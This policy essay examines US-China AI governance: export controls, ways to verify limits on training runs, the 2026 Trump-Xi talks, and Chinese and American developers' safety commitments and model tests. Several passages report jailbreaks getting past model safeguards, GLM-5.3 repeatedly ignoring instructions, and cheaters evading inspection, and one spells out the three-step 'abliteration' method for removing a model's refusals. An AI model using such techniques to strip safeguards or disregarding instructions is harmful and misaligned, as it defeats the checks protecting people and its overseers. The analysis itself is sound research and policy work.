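Yao Xu and Guo Borui, academics at Fudan University in Shanghai, had already criticised the policy essay that Amodei published in June. In *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), they argue that compulsory testing of large models would cost Anthropic little, because it already does such tests, but would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers. They also note that Amodei wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons only in domestic use, and write that the ban would apply everywhere if he cared about the long-term safety of humanity.

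The point about testing concerns motives, and a rule can be good even if it suits the company proposing it. The point about weapons is stronger, because an American promise not to use such weapons against Americans offers China nothing and so can't be part of a bargain between the two countries.

The day after the June essay came out, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. Yao and Guo take this as a warning to American companies that ally themselves with the state. A Chinese official might also conclude from it that China can't depend on American AI any more than on American chips.

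At least one Chinese engineer reasons about restraint much as American ones do. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of a blog post by Liu Shengyu, who writes kernels at DeepSeek and expects AI to match that work within six months to a year. Liu carries on because other companies' models "would develop all the same" if Liu slacked off. Liu also doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI to everyone openly and cheaply, and especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it. The post went viral, though that doesn't show how many of Liu's colleagues agree. Anyone who agrees would probably welcome a mutual slowdown but not one that left Anthropic ahead.

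### What China proposes instead

China's proposals mostly go through the United Nations. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 states that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposes using "unilateral coercive measures", which in practice means export controls, to disrupt the AI supply chain. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to host in Shanghai. Guo repeated in September 2026 that the UN should be the main channel.

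The Trump administration rejects that channel. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would not accept central control of AI by international bodies. The two governments therefore disagree about both what to negotiate and where to negotiate it.

Neither the 2023 initiative nor Li's proposal would cap the size of a training run or send inspectors into a data centre. On 14 September 2026, the day of Guo's first reply, Chinese authorities published a new version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates a classification of risks and recommends ways to deal with them. Beijing wants AI to be safe and under human control, but it has not offered to limit how fast anyone develops it.

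### Triolo's critique

Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, makes a fuller case against the controls in his 2025 essay in The Cairo Review. He says that researchers worried about AI safety first proposed limiting computing power to stop anyone from misusing AI, and that the proposal then narrowed to China alone without much thought about the consequences. He also quotes Amodei's own 2017 warning that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

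Triolo's main argument is that no safety standard can work worldwide unless China helps to write it, because Chinese and American companies build nearly all the leading models, and that the controls keep China from taking part. Washington had blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, which made it harder for them to take part in international conferences. Yet there were Chinese organisations to talk to about AI safety, and Triolo watched China present a new network of them at a closed meeting during the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

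He also fears that if one country seems close to AI with broadly human abilities, the other government might attack the data centres involved, by hacking or with weapons. Nobody will know exactly how close the country is, and its rival may feel it can't risk waiting. The more secret the work is, the more likely the rival is to misjudge the situation and attack.

Triolo wants the two governments to hold regular talks about the most advanced AI. He also wants to revive the international safety summits that Britain began in 2023 and have China participate fully. He would admit Chinese companies to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and move the whole industry towards open-weight models. Washington could build confidence by relaxing its controls on chips for running models while keeping those on chips for training.

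Later developments have weakened some of Triolo's argument. He wrote that American policy "will continue to preclude" progress towards an international safety regime. But the controls were already in force when the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk, and didn't stop them from setting up a continuing dialogue in 2026. He also described China's leading AI developers as civilian companies with "little or no links" to the military, but the procurement records that McFaul and Bresnick studied show Chinese military units asking for DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models. It has also become harder to separate running a model from training it. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt huge numbers of tasks and rewarding its successes, and most of that computing goes into running the model.

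Triolo also acknowledges, against his own case, that none of China's leading AI companies came when AI developers and safety researchers met in Singapore in 2025 to agree on research priorities. He found the Chinese government's position unclear. The controls may have been part of the reason for the companies' absence, but American blacklists can't explain why companies that weren't on them stayed away. His warning about a pre-emptive attack doesn't depend on any of this, and it applies just as much to a race without export controls.

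### Declaring and finding data centres

People who want a binding agreement don't expect to restore trust first. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, have drafted a complete treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require the registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. A single H100 would take about 80 years to perform 10^24 operations, so the largest unregistered cluster would take about five years to reach the training limit.

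Neither government has shown any interest in limits that strict. A milder treaty might require each country to declare any training run above 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, and to let the other side confirm that the model had passed agreed safety tests. Inspectors would still need to know where the chips are and what they are computing.

Each country would start by declaring its chips, large data centres and planned training runs. The United States and China make no such declarations to each other, though the EU and the United States have required similar reports from companies. The EU's AI Act obliges companies to notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10^25 operations. In 2023 President Biden ordered American companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at their peak, but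 Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

To catch a false declaration, the other side could first look for undeclared data centres. Satellite images already make big ones fairly easy to find. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the capacity of the largest sites from public permits and commercial satellite images that show cooling equipment and power connections. A government with spy satellites can presumably do better.

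How easy a secret run is to find depends on how much of a hurry the cheat is in. With its share of servers, networking and cooling, an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so a run of 10^25 operations could look like any of these:

| H100s used | Time to finish | Power needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 140 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 1 month | 14 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 10 months | 1.4 megawatts |

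A site that draws 140 megawatts needs its own substation and a lot of cooling, and would be hard to hide. One that draws 1.4 megawatts uses about as much power as a hospital and could fit in an ordinary office block. Electricity records would help detect sites between those sizes if the host country provided honest ones, but a cheat could mask the chips' power use by putting them next to an aluminium smelter, which uses far more. Power use also doesn't show whether a site is running a forbidden training run or hosting a shopping website.

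### Counting and inspecting the chips

Another approach is to count the chips as they leave the factory, since so few companies make them. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent. For thirteen years, American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and checked every vehicle leaving it that was large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet, and later Russian, inspectors did the same in Utah. But an AI chip is small enough to fit in a pocket, so inspectors would have to go inside the factories and count silicon wafers. They would need access to SMIC's factories as well as TSMC's, which nobody has agreed to.

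The count would also have to be extremely accurate. Suppose inspectors estimated that a country had the equivalent of three million H100s, but could be wrong by 1 per cent. The equivalent of 30,000 H100s could then go uncounted, enough to finish a training run of 10^25 operations in about ten days. Chips sold or smuggled before the treaty would probably cause a larger error, which later factory inspections could not correct.

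Inside a declared data centre, inspectors could do much better. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a record of the model parameters in their memory, and that developers should keep logs of how they trained each model. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that their records matched the logs. If a secret run had used a fraction f of the chips, the chance of missing it after inspecting n of them would be

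(1 − f)^n

Inspectors would need to examine about 300 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a run that used 1 per cent of the chips in a data centre, and about 3,000 if it used only 0.1 per cent. These numbers hold however large the data centre is, which makes sampling one of the more promising ideas. But the chips in use today don't keep the records this requires, and sampling can't catch chips at a site inspectors don't know about.

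### Devices that report what a chip is doing

Inspectors can't watch every chip all the time, so several proposals would have the hardware report on itself. Nvidia's H100 can already produce a signed statement that it is a genuine chip running approved software. The statement doesn't cover what the chip computes, and it relies on secrets stored in the server. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) showed in *TEE.fail* that an attacker with less than $1,000 of equipment could extract such secrets from modern Intel and AMD processors and use them to undermine the protection of Nvidia's chips too. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a government cheating in its own data centre would have.

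China is also unlikely to accept monitoring by an American chip. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in the H20, after American lawmakers proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied there were any backdoors. Both countries would need to be able to take a monitoring device apart to check that it didn't spy for the other.

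For that reason, some researchers prefer a separate device on the cables between chips. It would keep a sealed record of the data passing through, and a small computer that both sides trusted would later rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared work to check that the results matched. No developer would have to show its model to a rival's inspectors. But chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so results don't always match exactly, even when a developer is honest, and researchers still have to establish how much a cheater could hide in those differences.

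A simpler device would measure only how much data the chips exchange, because conventional training needs far faster links between chips than running a model does. This difference is also shrinking. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a training method that matched ordinary training in their tests while exchanging 500 times less data between groups of chips. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, also spends most of its time on work that looks like ordinary use.

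In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) identified six largely independent approaches to verification: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device separate from the chips, and three that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Together they could eventually let states check each other's large-scale AI work, because a state that cheated would have to defeat all six. But many of the devices don't exist yet, and researchers haven't tried hard enough to break the ones that do.

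The methods that rely on people could start much sooner than the devices, but they would be less useful in China, where an engineer who reported a secret project to foreigners would risk a long prison sentence. In the repeated game described earlier, whether restraint holds depends on how quickly cheating is discovered. Yearly inspections would be too slow to stop a training run that 10,000 chips can finish in a month, though they might still deter it.

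Better training methods will make verification harder. If Amodei is right that the cost of reaching a given ability falls fourfold a year, matching a model that takes 10^25 operations to train now will take a sixty-fourth as many in three years, and 156 H100s could do it in a month. To hold abilities constant, a treaty would have to lower its limit every year, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters. Inspections might therefore work for a few years but not for decades, unless the treaty also restricted research into better methods, which is much harder to monitor than chips.

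Today the two countries could verify only cruder limits. They could, for example, agree not to build new data centres above a gigawatt, which each could confirm by satellite, much as the 1963 test ban covered only the tests that everyone could detect. This would slow useful work as well as dangerous work and wouldn't affect chips already installed, but it would limit some new capacity.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

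The two presidents have not come close to even that. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists meetings in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, with a fourth expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Before the Washington meeting, Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president (*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). On the day of the meeting, he said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and said China felt the same (*Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, Political Wire, 2026).

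U.S. and Chinese officials had nevertheless just held a dialogue on AI, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. After the summit, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost the same. Both say the dialogue's purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", but the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence (SI)" and promises the next exchange "by November", while China promises it "in November".

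The incident channel could help prevent retaliation for an accident. If a swarm of American AI agents accidentally attacked a Chinese hospital's computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate unless Washington quickly explained it. But the other government may not answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The channel also depends on each government choosing to report what happened, so it doesn't help either find out what the other wants to hide.

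CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two sides agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. The analysts it cites thought the new working groups mattered because they could keep disputes from escalating, although the summit had produced no major breakthrough. This is probably the year's most relevant result for Triolo's worry about a panicked attack on a data centre.

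The results of the Shenzhen meeting are harder to establish, because the two governments describe it differently:

| Reported result | American version | Chinese version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Trump, in an interview with NBC | Absent from the official accounts |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent, in an interview with CNBC | Absent from the official accounts |
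| AI always under human control | Absent from both interviews as reported | Xi's remarks in the official accounts |
| Cooperation on "super intelligence" | Trump's remarks, as China reported them | In the fuller official account |

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) takes its headline from the NBC interview in which Trump said both leaders thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said he opposed strong AI regulation and wouldn't allow it.

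China's official accounts of Xi's meeting with Trump do not mention guardrails. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". In a longer Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Trump names super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. Reports of an agreement on minimum guardrails therefore rest on Trump's description of a conversation, and it would be a mistake to count them as a commitment by either government.

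The understanding on military decisions has slightly more behind it. Bessent discussed it in some detail with CNBC the next day, but he gave two versions, both quoted by AsiaOne. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and in the other, "no major military operation should be launched" without human involvement. The first would rule out a drone that picks its own targets, while the second might allow thousands of them once a general had approved the operation. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

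In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their official accounts of the meeting. The Shenzhen understanding covers more weapons but has weaker support, because China hasn't publicly confirmed it. Compliance with either agreement can't be inspected, since a satellite can't show whether an officer considered an AI system's recommendation or just pressed a button.

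The presidents are not known to have agreed in 2026 to any limit on the size of the models either country trains, the number of chips it uses or the pace of its AI development. Before the Washington summit, Campbell (2026) predicted in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping slowdown was unlikely but that narrower cooperation on the worst dangers was possible. So far, that narrower cooperation has consisted only of discussions.

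Britain wants to go further, and on 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called on all nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that he will use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and independent checks would be new for both. The compact is only a proposal, however. Unless the checks covered the size of training runs or the location of chips, it wouldn't provide the verification that a slowdown needs, and Trump's opposition to strong regulation makes even a modest version difficult.

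### Whether chips can buy an agreement

If Washington ever wants a mutual limit, it will have to offer Beijing something. Salib and Goldstein think relief from the export controls is the obvious offer, while Triolo and the Chinese government think the controls make Beijing less willing to agree. Events since 2025 partly support both views.

China has accepted chips as part of a bargain before. In July 2025 Lutnick said the government had included the return of H20 sales in a deal over rare-earth magnets, which American carmakers and arms manufacturers needed. In a mutual suspension of measures that November, China postponed new limits on rare-earth exports, and BIS postponed for a year a rule extending the Entity List's restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies. The United States can clearly bargain with export controls, but it has used them to secure minerals. When it allowed H200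 sales in December, it asked for a quarter of the revenue and nothing on AI safety.

Washington also has to offer something Beijing wants. Bessent told CNBC that there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200 because the Chinese were building up their own chip industry, though he thought they were probably many years behind. If he is right on both counts, offering the H200 would gain Washington very little, and it would have to offer Blackwell chips or chipmaking machines, the exports that supporters of denial consider most dangerous.

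There is less evidence in 2026 that the controls make Beijing refuse to talk. BIS announced its new limits on renting chips abroad three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport, and neither of the two official Chinese accounts mentions chips, although Xi may well have raised them in private. By contrast, Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. But China gives up almost nothing by talking about AI, so its willingness to talk doesn't show that it would accept a limit while the controls remained.

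Any limit would also have to account for the size of the American lead. If the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, a freeze would keep China at a tenth of the American level, and Beijing would see it as equivalent to export controls. An equal ceiling at China's present level would require the United States to switch off nine-tenths of its chips. A more likely compromise is a limit on the size of individual training runs, set at a level both countries could reach with the chips they have. China might still object, because the United States would keep its advantage in running models and in research.

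Even if they settled on a level, the trade would be awkward to carry out. Washington can't take back a chip once it is in China, but Beijing could expel inspectors at any time, as North Korea did in 2002. Delivering the chips in small batches would reduce that risk. Renting out computing power outside China would reduce it further, because the owner of a data centre in Malaysia, for example, can cut off a Chinese customer within minutes. Washington could offer more rented computing power while inspections continued in China and withdraw it if they stopped. At present, it is instead restricting rentals and considering sales.

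Developing the inspections would require cooperation that the controls discourage. Chinese and American engineers would have to design monitoring devices together and try to break them, and an American who shared technology for advanced chips with Chinese colleagues would probably need an export licence. This is a more specific version of Triolo's complaint, and a more useful one, because BIS could fix the problem with a narrow exception to the controls.

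All of this assumes that at least one government wants to trade chips for inspected limits on AI. Bessent said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", and that American companies needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump wants no limits on American AI, and China's foreign ministry has dismissed the idea of a slowdown. Washington has not publicly offered such a trade, so Beijing has never had to say whether it would accept.

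## How far Chinese developers have restrained themselves

Beijing has never promised to limit its AI development. Chinese companies have made smaller promises about safety since 2024, and American companies have made nearly the same ones. How well each group has kept its promises is the best available evidence on whether Chinese developers deserve more distrust than their American rivals.

### Three sets of promises

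In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised not to develop or deploy AI systems whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Each company would set its own limit on acceptable risk and publish a framework explaining it before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Zhipu, which develops the GLM models and calls itself Z.ai outside China, was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that other Chinese companies may also have been interested, since the organisers approached Chinese companies only shortly before the summit. MiniMax and 01.ai joined just before the Paris meeting (MLex, 2025).

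Nobody inspects the signatories, but the public can check whether they have published safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had done so by late 2025, all among the 20 signatories at the time. The eight signatories not listed include all three Chinese companies, as well as Mistral in France and IBM in the United States. Eight names drawn at random from the 20 would include all three Chinese companies about 5 per cent of the time. That suggests a real difference, but three companies is a small sample, and METR may have missed a document published only in Chinese.

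In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed their own safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance, which belongs to the government think tank CAICT. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the text closely follows the Seoul commitments. The summary in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists safety teams, rigorous testing of models, data protection, secure infrastructure, transparency and safety research. It lists nothing comparable to the most demanding Seoul promise, to stop if the risks are too high, so a company could do everything on the list and still release any model it chose.

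DeepSeek and other signatories disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying out the commitments, but these disclosures were self-reported. CAICT also runs safety assessments and invites companies to register for them, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A company that expects a bad result can presumably choose not to register.

The strictest Chinese document is a risk management framework that has no signatories. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, published it in 2025. It sets two thresholds for each danger. A model that crosses the "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and one that crosses the "red line" should be suspended. The laboratory can test other developers' models, but it can't make anyone suspend one. It applied the framework to leading models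 in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and deception by the models. None of the models crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for manipulating people. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published a new edition under the same title in February.

### What Chinese law requires

China also has binding rules, which its regulators enforce. Since 2023, companies have had to register a chatbot or image generator before offering it to the Chinese public. Regulators had registered 302 such systems by the end of 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The publication compares registration to licensing and says the process includes tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns.

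The technical standard behind registration shows what those concerns are. Its annex lists 31 risks, of which eight concern violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and nine concern discrimination. The list doesn't include helping someone build a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The standard requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it ought not to answer. A separate rule, in force since September 2025, requires visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated text, images and sound. These may help against fraud and fake news, but they don't affect how dangerous the model is.

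Both rules also apply too late in a model's development to slow developers down. They cover services and content, and the registration rule exempts research and any product not offered to the public in China. A developer can therefore train a model of any size and post its parameters on an American website without registering it.

Beijing deals with catastrophic risk mainly through its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is advisory. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that after issuing its rules on generative AI, the internet regulator didn't rush to write more binding law and used yearly updates to the framework to keep its influence. Official concern seems to be growing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because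 it considered the risk unlikely in the near term. By September 2026, the regulator was warning about loss of control and AI's use in biology.

| Measure | Binding? | Main subject | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No | Catastrophic risk | Nobody |
| AI Industry Alliance commitments, 2024 | No | General safety practice | The companies themselves |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework, 2025 | No | Catastrophic risk | Its authors, by testing models |
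| Registration, 2023 | Yes | Political content, discrimination | The regulator, before launch |
| Labelling, 2025 | Yes | Fakes and misinformation | The regulator |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026 | No | Both political and catastrophic risk | Nobody |

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese official who promises "safe" AI may mean political stability as much as controllable AI. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI and seriously constrain what individual companies and scientists can do.

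Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) suggest that Chinese developers follow the state's priorities. To measure censorship, CAISI (2025) asks a model politically sensitive questions and calculates the average share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that its answers agree with. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports a good deal of censorship in DeepSeek's models. It also reports that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when the tester used a common "jailbreak", a form of words that gets a model to ignore its training. The American models complied with 8 per cent.

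DeepSeek could evidently train a model to avoid a subject when the government insisted. Its weak protection against misuse in 2025 therefore seems to reflect its priorities more than its ability, although political refusals may be easier to train because the forbidden subjects are well known. DeepSeek's compliance is mildly encouraging for people who want an agreement with Beijing, because it suggests that Chinese developers would obey a safety rule that their government cared about and checked.

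### Tests of the 2026 models

Chinese developers have published some safety tests of their own. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek rated its R1 model moderately safe, about level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer with the filters used on its own service. Moonshot tried a range of jailbreaks on Kimi K2, and Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a separate model that screens for harmful questions and answers. This work is useful but mostly concerns everyday misuse. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), when Z.ai released the model in June 2026 it reported no results for safeguards, hacking ability or resistance to attackers who try to take over an AI agent.

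CAISI ran those tests itself. It gave the model 30 requests with a stated malicious purpose, such as sabotage, then repeated them using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both with and without the jailbreak. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that required turning a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. These tasks had no stated malicious purpose, and the model never refused over as many as 300 steps. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

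An attacker can therefore get help from GLM-5.2 as long as they don't reveal that they plan an attack. Z.ai could fairly reply that security engineers make the same requests for good reasons. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but it tested the American models' safeguards through their makers' services, with the makers' filters on. The comparison is therefore a good guide to what criminals can get from each company, though not to how carefully Z.ai runs its own service.

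In July, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model had to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models (CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, on a network with no defenders and a planted way in. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack in these tests.

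The two institutes published those results on 23 July. Moonshot had already said it would release the model's weights (its parameters) by 27 July, and it went ahead with the release. By October, though, Concordia AI was reporting that Kimi had taken steps to curb cyberattacks.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model only on its own servers can correct a mistake. The UK institute found a jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious hacking question OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards for all users at once, although the institute couldn't confirm that the final version worked. If GPT-5.5 had been open-weight, everyone who had downloaded it could have kept using the old version.

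Users can also remove the safeguards from a published model. One method, called abliteration, takes three steps:

1. Give the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record the activity inside it for each.
2. Subtract the average for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds roughly to refusing.
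3. Alter the parameters so that the model can no longer produce activity in that direction.

The altered model keeps most of its abilities and rarely refuses anything. CAISI didn't try altering GLM-5.2 this way, so a determined attacker could get at least as much from the model as CAISI did.

Z.ai was more careful with its next model, GLM-5.3. It launched the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer "publicly justifying a delayed open release" on safety grounds.

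Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring work only where someone chooses to run them, so a criminal who downloads the weights can leave them out. The training comes with the download, but abliteration can undo it. Baptista and Chen of Reuters cite critics who said that safeguards are harder to enforce on any model that people can download and alter.

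Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the security firm Irregular also found reasons for concern. In its tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex cyberattacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model. The model also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This disobedience matters more than the hacking result to people who worry about losing control of AI.

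According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything comparable. Limiting access in this way is a much more useful precaution than a two-week delay, which gives defenders very little time to fix anything.

Z.ai makes a reasonable argument for publishing anyway. It wants small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software to have the same tools as Anthropic's chosen partners, and it says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws. Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. Open weights also make a model easier to inspect. CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on its own machines without asking Z.ai, while a Chinese institute that wanted to study Mythos would need Anthropic's permission. But outsiders can examine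 a model this way only after its developer has given up control of it.

The Chinese government could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not regard publishing them as an unacceptable risk. Officials may become stricter, since Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* expects that Beijing could introduce different rules for different levels of risk. But limits wouldn't necessarily show restraint. A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* couldn't tell whether talk of restrictions reflected worries about safety or about foreigners acquiring Chinese know-how. China had new export controls on AI by late October, but Concordia AI did not expect them to end open-weight releases.

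### The same test for American companies

Nine of the twelve frameworks on METR's list come from American companies, so on publishing a policy they did much better than the Chinese signatories. Their record on following those policies and leaving them intact is mixed:

| Company | Promise | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Stronger safeguards for a model that might help novices make biological weapons | Kept in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4 |
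| OpenAI | Extra safety tests before publishing the weights of gpt-oss | Kept in August 2025, after a delay |
| Google | Safety information for each major model | Late: weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in March 2025 |
| xAI | A final safety framework by May 2025 | Late: published in August, after Grok 4 |
| OpenAI | Set safeguards before releasing a high-risk model | Weakened in April 2025 |
| Anthropic | No training of more powerful models without adequate safeguards | Dropped in February 2026 |

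OpenAI's gpt-oss is the closest American counterpart to GLM-5.3. Before publishing the weights, OpenAI trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a hostile user could do with it. It published the model after concluding that even these copies did not reach its threshold for high risk. Since users can remove a model's safeguards, this is the obvious test to run, and Z.ai could have run it during its two-week delay. But gpt-oss was well behind OpenAI's best models, so publishing it was an easier decision.

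The two promises that the companies weakened or dropped are more revealing than the late documents, because both changes concerned competition. OpenAI's revised policy allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had promised in 2023 not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were good enough. When it dropped that promise, it argued that stopping alone would help nobody while rivals pressed ahead. Anthropic was applying the argument against relying on Chinese restraint to other American companies. The argument may be correct, but it means that American developers also make their restraint depend on what rivals do.

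American law has begun to replace some of these promises. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Before that, critics could only complain that a company had broken its word. Within weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI says it complied.

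### Country, commercial position or law

Chinese developers' decision to publish weights, at least, looks mostly commercial. If they were less careful because of their nationality, they would probably have made similar decisions whatever their business. Z.ai (also called Zhipu), Moonshot and DeepSeek have to win users from better-known American companies, and free models are good advertising. By contrast, a company that makes its money by selling access to the best model loses nothing by keeping the weights secret. The trend towards publishing weights has not hurt Zhipu's shareholders. According to South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, its shares had risen by nearly 820 per cent since January by the time it announced the full release of GLM-5.2, shortly after Anthropic had suspended two of its best models on US government orders.

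Chinese companies also differ in whether they release their models openly. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, in The Strategist, cites Moonshot staff who said the company's researchers favoured open models while its marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed ones. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, publishes only some of its models. Meta released its leading models openly for years while it was trying to catch up with OpenAI.

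Commercial position doesn't explain the missing frameworks nearly as well. Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada weren't leading the field either, yet all three published frameworks. Regulation may explain more. Chinese developers have to satisfy a regulator who tests for political content, but no Chinese law requires them to publish a plan for catastrophic risk. They may also have less to gain from a voluntary document, because foreign governments are unlikely to trust it and their own government doesn't ask for it. This is partly a difference between countries, but it comes more from the government's priorities than from the developers' characters.

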